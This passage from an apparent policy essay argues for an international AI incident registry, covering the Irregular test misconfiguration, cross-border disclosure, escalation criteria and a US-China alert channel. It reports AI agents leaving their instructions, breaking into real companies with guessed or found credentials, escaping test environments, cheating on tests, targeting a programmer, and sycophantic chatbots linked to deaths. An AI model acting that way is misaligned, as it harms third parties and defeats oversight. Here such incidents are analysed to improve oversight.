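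All three incidents involved Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks on behalf of developers. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 "advanced simulations". This figure covers several developers' models and only the more complex tests, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's rate. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because the tests asked models to hack something.

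A low incident rate is reassuring only if use is also low. If one run in 47,000 went wrong and customers started a million runs a day, there would be about 21 incidents every day.

Exposure depends partly on how well potential victims defend themselves. In Irregular's tests, models attacked a real company that lacked several common security practices. Irregular wrote that most frontier models would find such a target easy, and concluded that the incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. That is reasonable as a judgement of capability, but the exposure looks worse, because many small organisations have weak security and most frontier models could apparently break into them.

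Outsiders will find it hard to judge the evidence for Irregular's account. The Record quotes a critic, Woodward, who noted that the company gave no dates and no criteria for verifying its improvements. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," he said. Registry staff could ask Irregular for the missing details, but the company could refuse.

Combining the four judgements into one score could give a severe harm with weak evidence the same "medium" as a mild harm with strong evidence, even though the first needs an investigation and the second needs a repair. A single score for a whole model causes a similar problem. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helps to lead two international assessments of AI, has argued for assessing risk capability by capability, because a model may be excellent at one task and poor at another. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights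 from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records his argument from a discussion in February.

### Four kinds of combined risk

Several models may fail in the same way. If agents from four developers all cheat on tests, a government cannot solve the problem by changing supplier, and a company that uses one model to check another may find that both make the same mistake. A shared failure also suggests a shared cause, such as a training method that most developers use. Bengio drew this inference about the Hugging Face breach in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations panel that he co-chairs. He said the breach was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals, meaning goals that conflict with what the developer intended, and that it raised serious questions about how developers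 train agents.

A dangerous capability matters more in a model that also acts outside its instructions. If an agent can break into computer systems but does only what its user asks, the main risk is misuse, while one that ignores its instructions but can do very little is mostly a nuisance. The UN panel names three conditions that could together cause people to lose control of an agent: its goal conflicts with what they intended, it can act on that goal, and nothing in its surroundings prevents it. Different people often hold the evidence for each condition. An evaluator may have measured the capability, while the developer has transcripts showing the misbehaviour and a contractor knows how the test environment was set up.

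People can also use several models or tools together. Safety researchers have found that combined models can sometimes produce harmful results that each model would refuse or fail to produce alone. A safety test of one model cannot rule this out, and the developer of each model may see only requests that look harmless. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten models make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A registry could use incident reports to learn which combinations people use and suggest that evaluators test those first.

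AI agents can start interacting without anyone planning it. Bengio said in February that agents had begun doing so once people released them, and that the early signs were "a bit concerning". Five months later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were communicating on an improvised message board.

Many organisations may depend on one supplier or share one weakness. Several developers may hire the same testing contractor, rent computers from the same cloud company or run the same package-management program. A single fault can affect all of them at once, although each will probably report it as its own problem.

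### When a capable model leaves its instructions

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why staff cannot just multiply two test results. Suppose a developer runs an agent 10,000 times, and in 2 per cent of the runs it leaves its assigned scope, meaning that it does something its instructions do not allow. Suppose also that the model can complete a certain harmful task in 30 per cent of tests. If the two are independent, the number of runs with both is

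10,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 60

But they may be related. If the model can complete the task in 80 per cent of the runs in which it leaves its scope, the number is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.80 = 160

The table keeps the overall rates at 2 and 30 per cent and changes only the relationship between them.

| Can complete the task when outside its scope | Runs with both | Can complete the task in all other runs |
|---|---|---|
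| 5% | 10 | 30.5% |
| 30% | 60 | 30.0% |
| 80% | 160 | 29.0% |
| 100% | 200 | 28.6% |

The number of dangerous runs varies by a factor of 20, but the rate in all other runs hardly changes, because they make up 98 per cent of the total. A developer could therefore publish both overall rates accurately, and readers still could not tell whether there had been 10 dangerous runs or 200.

There are good reasons to expect the risk that an agent leaves its scope to be related to the risk that it completes a harmful task. Internet access gives an agent both a way out of its scope and tools for a harmful task. Long runs give it more time for both, and Irregular found that incidents in its tests usually came late, often after hundreds of steps. But one risk can also be lower when the other is higher. An agent that leaves its scope mainly because it is confused may be less able than usual to do anything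 difficult.

Registry staff would have to ask the developer to examine a random sample of the 200 runs in which the agent left its scope. If the developer checked 50 and found the capability in 40, it would probably be present in about 140 to 180 of the 200.

Even then, 160 is the number of runs in which an agent had gone outside its instructions and could have completed the task. It is not a forecast of harmful events, because the agent may not have tried. The panel's third condition, a permissive environment, might reduce the number further. If only one run in ten had an open route to outside systems, independently of the other conditions, 160 would fall to 16. But an open route may be why the agent went outside its instructions, in which case most of the 160 runs would have had one.

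### When two developers report the same fault

The same caution about independence applies to faults at different companies. Suppose that two developers each report a misconfigured test that let a model reach the internet, and that any one test environment has a 5 per cent chance of such a fault. If the developers use separate environments, the chance that both have the fault is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 per cent

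If both developers use the same environment from one contractor, a single fault affects both, and the chance of the pair of reports is 5 per cent. That is 20 times the chance if they use separate environments.

The odds of a shared fault also depend on how plausible staff thought a shared environment was before the reports arrived, so they are not necessarily 20 to 1. If staff had put the chance at one in ten, the odds were 1 to 9. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69 per cent. If they had put it at one in 100, the probability would be only about 17 per cent.

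The ratio of 20 also assumes that staff had these two developers and this fault in mind before they looked. More often, somebody reading through many reports notices that two of them match. Suppose a registry follows ten developers and 20 kinds of fault, and each fault has a 5 per cent chance of occurring at each developer, independently of the others. The chance that at least two developers will have the same kind of fault is about 83 per cent, so staff should expect to find a match somewhere. Even if shared suppliers made a match certain, finding one would be only 1.2 times as probable as it was without them (1 ÷ 0.83).

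A pattern that someone picked out afterwards is still a useful lead, but staff need to test it against evidence that they did not use to find it. They could ask both developers which contractor ran the test, on what dates and with what settings. If a contractor's environment is at fault, its other customers should have the same problem and developers that never hired it should not, which staff could also check.

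### Meta, Google and Irregular

The incidents at Irregular were a real case of this kind. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July 2026. On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had exploited a security flaw in another company during a test. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta said Irregular had misconfigured the test and accidentally given the model internet access. Irregular called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had described.

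Google's incidents became public in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal. In May its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during Irregular's tests, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Gemini's task was to obtain data from an invented company that happened to share its name with a real one, and Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's service. In two other runs it searched the web for the name, found login details that belonged to other companies, and used them.

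Staff would have more direct evidence of a shared cause here, so they would not need the 20-to-1 ratio. The developers all named Irregular, and on 18 September Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four customers, including OpenAI, were part of the same issue. The details also match, since Irregular had already explained that its engineers chose a fictional company name without realising that it coincided with a real domain, and that models had attacked the real site in a handful of runs. Separate mistakes at separate contractors would be very unlikely to produce that same sequence of events twice.

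The evidence still calls for some caution because it comes from Irregular and its customers, all of which had reasons to prefer a simple configuration error to a more troubling explanation. Irregular published its account before its audit was finished and before Google's incidents were public. The account mentions one case in which a model strayed to a different site and found login details there, while Google describes two such cases of its own. Irregular may have been describing only some of its customers, or it may have learned more later.

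The number of companies the models broke into is also unclear. Adding three for Anthropic, three for Google and one for Meta gives seven, before counting OpenAI. But Irregular says different models targeted the same real domain, so several developers may have counted the same victim. Outsiders cannot check, because neither Google nor Meta named the companies involved.

The shared fault explains why the models had internet access, but not why they used it to attack real companies. Models from several developers did so, but this is weaker evidence of a common failure in the models than it seems, because they were all taking the same test, with the same misleading name. Irregular says that the models mistook the real site for part of the exercise, and that they stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs. Different tests from different contractors would give much better evidence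 of how widespread the behaviour is.

The developers' accounts of their models' behaviour also differ. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google did not regard its incidents as misalignment, because the model stopped each time it realised it had entered a real service. The Information reported that Meta's model had altered its victim's internal systems, but Meta's statement did not confirm this. A registry could record one environment fault with high confidence and, separately, a possible common tendency in the models with much lower confidence.

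It should also keep these cases apart from other "escapes" that summer, because the remedies differ. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* points out that in the Hugging Face case, an OpenAI agent found its own way to the internet through a previously unknown flaw. OpenAI has also described tests by the UK's AISI in which the testers had deliberately turned on internet access. OpenAI's environment needs better isolation from the internet, Irregular's setup needs correcting, and AISI's tests need closer supervision.

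Irregular told the affected developers in late July, but the public did not learn about Google's incidents until about seven weeks later. Google had not thought them worth announcing because the companies had suffered no harm. That view is at least defensible if the incidents are considered alone. Combined with the other reports, however, Google's would have shown that one contractor's mistake had affected four leading developers, and other customers of such contractors could have checked their own tests.

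Semafor reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access entirely for the models it tests. That should prevent a repeat, but Irregular has argued that realistic hacking tests sometimes need the internet. If its new tests understate what models can do, the results for several developers will be too low for the same reason, so agreement between those results would be poor evidence that they are right.

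### A duty that nobody has

Few laws would have required anyone to make these connections. The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 20 jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026. These include the EU, the UK, Brazil, India, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China, where nearly all the leading developers are based.

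One study found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of reporting for serious AI incidents. Under each, one organisation reports on what it controls: a developer on its model, a company on its use of a model, or a public body on itself. None requires anyone to combine reports from different providers or compare failures across models, and none creates a body to maintain an overall picture. The EU's rules are the most complete, but they still produce a separate view of each provider. One provision outside the EU directs a supervisor to understand the combined use of models by the firms it licenses, but it covers one sector and relies on voluntary reports.

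Much of the material to combine does not exist either. Ten of the 20 jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. Among the 20, only the EU has a binding duty in force for developers to report serious incidents.

Where rules exist, reports often go to regulators set up for other purposes. Eight of the provisions use channels built for financial crime, cyber incidents, data breaches or online safety. A bank might therefore report a fault in a model to a financial supervisor while a hospital reports the same fault to a privacy regulator, and neither regulator would know about the other report.

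Leaving the United States out of the study probably does not explain the gap. Schwab and colleagues cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared California's SB 53 with the EU's AI Act and found no mechanism in either for adding up related incidents that individually fall below the reporting threshold. Twenty small break-ins with a common cause could all go unreported under such rules, even if together they showed that a model was unsafe.

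Some financial rules on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep working through disruptions, require each firm to combine its own incidents and look for common root causes. Schwab and colleagues found nothing equivalent for AI. An AI version would have to go further, because a developer that combined only its own incidents would not have discovered that Irregular's other customers had the same problem.

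The study covers only written rules, so some officials may still compare reports informally. But an official with no duty to combine reports may lack permission to share them, and the work can easily stop when that person changes jobs.

### The International AI Safety Report

Two international groups of scientists already assess evidence about AI from many sources. The older group produces the International AI Safety Report, which began in 2023 when the UK government led 28 countries and the EU in launching it. Its experts review what researchers know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, but they do not collect individual incident reports as a registry would. They also deliberately avoid telling governments what to do.

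Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report, said at the February discussion that the report's purpose was to establish what is known. She and Bengio thought a step was missing between the evidence and legislation. They suggested that scientists could set out possible policies and their likely consequences without choosing among them.

The report has limited access to evidence. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed research, which excludes the most current information because companies keep it private. Nobody systematically collects or publishes data on the capabilities and effects of current systems. An annual report that relies on published research will therefore tend to describe models that developers have already replaced.

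The 2026 edition came out before the summer's containment failures, so it could not assess them. At the February discussion, Bengio said the change since 2025 that most needed attention was the growing autonomy of agents, which could work for hours or days with passwords and internet access and with less human supervision than a chatbot. He also mentioned psychological effects on users that experts had not imagined a year earlier. The warning about agents was good but general, and Google and Meta could not have learned from it that a particular contractor had left a test connected to the internet.

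### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members, who come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. They produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and shorter briefs on urgent subjects. Like the International AI Safety Report, these publications inform policy without prescribing it. The UN provides a secretariat but does not review or approve the findings.

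The UN scientific panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, describes criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks and growing evidence of agents that violate their instructions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The panel also linked sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce what users already believe, to severe mental health incidents, including documented deaths. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* reports that the first comprehensive assessment is due in 2027.

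Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said that its members required broad scientific consensus before they accepted a finding (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026). This requirement makes the findings harder to dismiss, but it can exclude a new combination of risks that only a few people have noticed. Private data is also a problem for the panel, which found that existing safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies choose to disclose (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*).

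The panel moved much faster on the Hugging Face breach, releasing a brief on 21 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. The brief assesses combined risk within one incident, describing simultaneous failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response" (quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*). The panel also warned that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

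A registry could do this kind of work continuously, using confidential reports as well as published ones. The panel's public description mentions no right to see a developer's logs, so the panel had little chance of finding anything that the published accounts of the breach left out.

The panel and the International AI Safety Report also overlap as sources, because Bengio helps to lead both and both rely heavily on the same published research. Registry staff should therefore give agreement between them less weight than agreement between independent sources.

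### Speculation and dissent

The main objection to combining reports is that it encourages speculation. Someone looking for connections will usually find some, and a story that joins several uncertain claims can sound more convincing than any one of them while being less likely to be true. Suppose an analyst argues that a model has a dangerous capability, that it tends to depart from its instructions, and that a weakness would let it reach external systems. If each claim has an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 34 per cent.

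A registry's mistakes would also hurt the organisations it names. If it wrongly announced that a contractor had caused failures at four developers, the contractor could lose most of its customers before anyone corrected the entry. An overconfident registry would soon lose its sources as well, because developers are not required to keep sending it reports.

A registry can reduce this danger by stating how confident it is in each step and in the conclusion. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, reserves the word "likely" for probabilities of at least 66 per cent. It separately grades its confidence based on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. An AI registry could adopt similar terms and later check its record. If staff gave each of 20 claims an 80 per cent probability, about 16 should turn out to be true.

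The UN panel took a related approach in its brief on Hugging Face, separating what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people would stay in control. Yet the brief's press release announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Common Dreams put the word "unravelling" in its headline. Qualifications are easily lost, so a registry should put its confidence level in the same sentence as the claim, including in the summary that most people will read.

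Staff who disagree should be able to record a dissent. In the Irregular case, one assessor might argue that models from several developers share a dangerous tendency, while another replies that they all behaved this way because of one badly designed test. Publishing only what both accept, that a contractor had misconfigured a test, would hide the more important disagreement. A published dissent would show evaluators which experiment could settle the question, such as running the same models in a differently designed test.

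Recording dissent has drawbacks. Busy officials may take any disagreement as a reason to wait, and a company could quote the one assessor who took its side. A member government could also press its nationals on the staff to object to every unwelcome finding. A registry could make this harder by requiring dissenters to give their reasons and state what evidence would change their minds.

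## Who sees the evidence and who is warned

Once staff have assessed a report, they must decide who may read it and whether anyone needs an urgent warning. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and learn from other people's failures. Volunteers, for example, traced some of the 2026 incidents through public web records. Confidentiality protects companies' trade secrets and victims whose systems are still open to attack, and it keeps useful knowledge from attackers. It also encourages developers to keep reporting, since they will probably stop if their secrets are published.

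Staff can avoid part of this conflict by splitting a report, since it is usually safe to publish the fact that agents broke into a company long before it is safe to publish how they did it. Some information also needs to stay secret longer than other information. A software flaw becomes much less sensitive once most users have installed the fix, and a trade secret may lose its value within a year or two, but instructions for making a dangerous pathogen should never be published.

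### Five tiers of access

A registry could divide its readers into five tiers:

| Tier | What it receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Registry staff | The full report, with names, logs and test conditions | On filing |
| Affected parties | Details of what touched or threatens their own systems | As soon as staff know whom to tell |
| Member governments | Severity, confidence, and the products and countries at risk | Within days, or at once if lives are at risk |
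| Developers | A description of the failure and a way to test for it | Once affected parties have had a chance to protect themselves |
| Public | A short entry, and later a fuller one | After a repair, or on a date fixed in advance |

Those who are warned would also send information back to the staff. An affected company may find traces in its logs that change the staff's assessment, and a developer that runs the suggested test may find the same ability in its own model.

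Recipients need to know what they may pass on. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels, for this. "Red" information is for the named recipients only, "amber" for their organisations and for clients who need it, "green" for the wider professional community, and "clear" for everyone. The labels have no legal force, but a team that ignores them may soon stop receiving information.

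Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If 30 governments each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking a finding in a given month, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26 per cent.

Some government agencies use unrepaired flaws to break into computer systems. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. China requires makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days. Registry staff should therefore give the technical details to the maker first, and tell governments only what they need to protect people.

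### One finding on its way through

Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, can take over a pump controller that many water companies use. The model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts by exploiting a flaw nobody knew about. The evaluator sends the registry the full method and test conditions. The registry's staff ask a second evaluator to repeat the test, and the model succeeds in 9 of 40 attempts.

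On 3 March, staff send the manufacturer a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it, but not the model's name, which the manufacturer does not need. Two days later, they tell member governments that a model can exploit a flaw in this controller, how sure they are, and which countries use the controller. National authorities advise water companies to disconnect the controllers from the internet, which the companies can do without waiting for a repair.

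On 12 March other developers receive a version of the test that uses an imitation controller with a different, harmless flaw. Two find that their models can do much the same. The manufacturer releases a fix on 20 April. On 1 June, after most water companies have installed it, the registry publishes the product's name, the success rates and the test conditions. The staff keep the attack method confidential, along with the model's name until its developer releases it.

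The flaw is now fixed, but three models can still find and exploit similar flaws. Staff would have to keep the entry open and ask for a new test on a different device whenever one of the models changes.

### The comparison with software flaws

The first half of this story follows coordinated disclosure, the usual practice for software vulnerabilities. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately, gives it time to prepare a repair, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. The team waits another 30 days for users to install the repair if the maker meets the deadline, but normally publishes anyway if it doesn't. Project Zero has no legal power over these companies, so the deadline is its main means of pressure, and a registry could use one too. In July 2026, OpenAI and JFrog took only three weeks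 to go from the private report on Artifactory to JFrog's public account.

Coordination becomes harder as more parties take part. In June 2017 researchers privately told chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws that affected most of the world's computers. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders worked out some of the details and the news came out on 3 January. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the government's computer emergency team before the news came out. A registry with an agreed list of recipients could at least prevent such an omission.

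The comparison with software flaws is limited because a dangerous capability is harder to remove. Software makers can usually repair a flaw without removing anything users want. But the skill that lets a model break into a controller also lets it help the manufacturer find the flaw, so removing that skill would make the model less useful. Developers also may not know how to remove it without harming the model's other abilities. They can add safeguards or restrict access, but somebody may get round the safeguards. If the developer has published the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies.

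The people who can reduce the danger often work outside the AI developer, for example at water companies or firms that make DNA to order. A 90-day disclosure deadline gives a manufacturer time for one defined repair, but these organisations may need years, and other developers may reach the same capability in the meantime. Registry staff could instead set dates to review whether a finding should stay secret, and ask each time whether potential victims have become safer and whether attackers have probably learned of it anyway.

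### What developers tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already runs something like the developers' tier. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function
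- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society

The second half of the invented example would fit the last category. But the agreement covers exchanges between member companies and does not make any government a recipient, though a company may still tell one separately. Developers outside the forum, including the Chinese ones, would have to learn of a finding some other way.

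All four developers whose models attacked real companies during Irregular's tests were members of the forum. Irregular itself told its customers about the fault, and nothing public indicates whether the developers also shared information about it through the forum. A registry would be more useful to other parties if the forum sent it even a monthly count of exchanges in each category.

### Eight criteria for a warning

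Most reports can wait for the ordinary timetable. For the few that cannot, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors go through them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident are the assessors?
2. Does an existing law exclude this kind of case, as some do for military uses? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
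3. Has a model helped with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, has someone copied out its weights, or has the developer lost control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has confirmed any harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, assess them as a group.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
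6. Does containing the incident require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a failure relevant to other systems or countries?

"Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate. Assessors choose it if an incident meets criterion 3, or if it causes severe harm and spreads across borders. "Alert" means that others should have the information or may need help, and it covers near misses and cross-border cases without severe harm. Assessors discard all other incidents.

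The researchers walked ten incidents through the criteria:

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made sexualised images of people without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
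| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot; AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-made articles | Escalate |
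| A pro-Kremlin network of websites seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

The five escalations, two alerts and three discards do not measure accuracy, because the same team designed the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results without an independent list of right answers. The two Russian cases overlap, since both draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database. The team also never tested the trigger for weapons assistance on a confirmed case, because the ricin plot did not pass the check for AI involvement.

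Two of the escalations are less well supported than the others. Gomez and colleagues write that both cases passed the severity test because the individual deepfakes, and the individual chatbot conversations, were grouped together, but they also report that neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining scores across categories. Under a strict reading of the criteria, both would apparently have been alerts, leaving three escalations out of ten. Escalation may still have been the better response to Grok, which produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak, but the assessors seem to have used their own judgement to fill a gap in the written rules.

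Criterion 3 is the most useful part for frontier models. The researchers borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require even a single case of smallpox to be reported. They consider a warning justified before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the danger and its results. For example, a developer may notice that someone has copied a model's weights, but it will not see what the thief does with them. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met this criterion on 5 July, six days before the attack, when OpenAI discovered that its agents had taken over an internal server.

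The criteria work less well for continuous harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show signs of serious mental distress. Because this problem always crosses borders, the framework would trigger an alert either every day or never. The researchers suggest agreeing on a normal level and escalating when the rate, severity or distribution of harm changes abnormally, much as banks monitor fraud losses. Developers would first have to use the same categories and publish figures continuously, but at present they release only occasional studies.

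Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that spotting a pattern across companies requires shared definitions and agreements to exchange data. Even these measures would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, which left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence agencies and journalists found them, so a registry would need contacts with both.

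### False alarms and delay

A false alarm wastes money and attention, and may damage a company that did nothing wrong. A late warning leaves people exposed when they could have protected themselves. If F is the cost of a false alarm, D the cost of failing to warn about a real danger, and p the probability that the danger is real, warning is worthwhile when

p × D > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + D)

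If failing to warn does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, staff should warn whenever the probability that the danger is real (p) exceeds 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Roughly 20 out of 21 warnings issued at that threshold would be false.

Most recipients would not put up with that for long. Suppose a registry receives 1,000 reports a year, and ten of them need an international response. If its criteria catch nine of the ten and wrongly select 5 per cent of the others, it will send about 59 warnings, of which only nine, or 15 per cent, are warranted. Officials who have checked several empty warnings may put off checking the next one. F therefore grows with every false alarm, and the formula leaves this out unless staff adjust for it.

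A second check could remove most of the false alarms, but it takes time, which is how OpenAI explained its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. A registry could immediately send a short alert, marked as unconfirmed, and request only simple precautions such as checking logs or replacing passwords. It would keep "escalate" for cases that had passed the second check or met criterion 3. It should also withdraw mistaken alerts as prominently as it sent them, and publish its yearly false alarm rate.

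### When the country of origin objects

A government may not want others to hear about an incident at one of its companies because it fears a lawsuit, a loss of trade or the exposure of a military project, or because it sincerely thinks the staff are wrong. Gomez and colleagues offer their criteria as input for "legitimate decision-makers", which leaves open who decides.

Requiring the country of origin to consent to a warning would be simple and would make governments more willing to join. But the United States and China could then block warnings about almost every frontier model. A vote among members would be slow, and countries might vote with their allies.

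It would be better to let the registry's director decide whether to send the warning, after giving the objecting government a short fixed period, perhaps 24 hours, to correct the facts. The registry would send the objection with the warning so that recipients could weigh it. This works if the evidence came from a victim, an evaluator or another country. If the objecting government supplied the evidence in confidence, the registry would have to respect the terms or expect no more reports. Staff could still use the evidence to work out what to ask other sources, and could agree with members in advance on a few exceptions to confidentiality, such as an imminent threat to life.

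A government that loses such an argument can leave the registry or stop its companies from reporting. The director would have to consider this, and would probably sometimes stay silent about a minor case to keep a source that might later report a major one.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to arrange warnings directly with each other. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent told CNBC that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and non-state actors (reported in Hong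 Kong by 信報財經新聞, *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*).

President Trump and President Xi Jinping approved the idea at their Washington summit that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. Both announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement calls it AI.

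Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi called for keeping AI under human control (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

Neither government has explained how the channel will work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two sides would share. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

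China's side appears to have thought about these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, draws on information from a person involved in the negotiations. It proposes that China and the United States first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Agreed consequences for failing to report would make the channel stricter than a registry without enforcement powers, though the commentary does not suggest a penalty.

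It is uncertain whether the November dialogue took place. On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance it, and he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to the Chinese account of their talks, the two sides would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, although VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this.

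The dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported on 21 November that China and the United States had confirmed the next session for 27 November. By early December there appeared to be no public confirmation that the session had happened or that the channel was working.

Even with a working channel, the two governments could share only what they know. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. US federal law does not require such reports, and the Chinese rule that Wei and Heim cite does not cover accidents. The US government could therefore promise in good faith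 to warn China about a runaway agent, but learn of it only from the news, as California's officials did in July.

The experts VOA interviewed also place the threshold differently. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the one at Australia's Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

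A government that receives a warning might not believe it. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. A government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Logs would help, but they could reveal secrets about the model, and the victim might suspect tampering. A report that the developer had filed with an international registry before the victim complained would be harder to dismiss, because neither government could have written it afterwards to support its account.

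## How bodies without enforcement powers have changed conduct in other fields

A registry could not make a government act on a warning, even if the government believed it. Bodies in aviation, nuclear power, public health and finance have worked under the same limit for decades. Some of their findings led companies and governments to change what they did, while others had little effect until after a disaster.

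### Who can act on a finding

A body without powers relies on people who have some hold over the source of a danger, or who are exposed to it themselves:

- Regulators can turn a recommendation into a binding rule.
- Insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover.
- Buyers can choose another supplier or, like many travellers during the SARS outbreak of 2003, stay at home.
- Courts can treat a published warning as evidence that a company knew about a danger.
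- Peers, meaning other organisations in the same business, can put pressure on a careless one if its accident would hurt them too.
- Operators who did not know about a danger can often remove it once someone tells them.

Informing operators is the easiest of these because nobody has to force them to act. Lawsuits can hinder the others, since people who expect to be sued write less down. Partly for this reason, US law bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

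### Aviation

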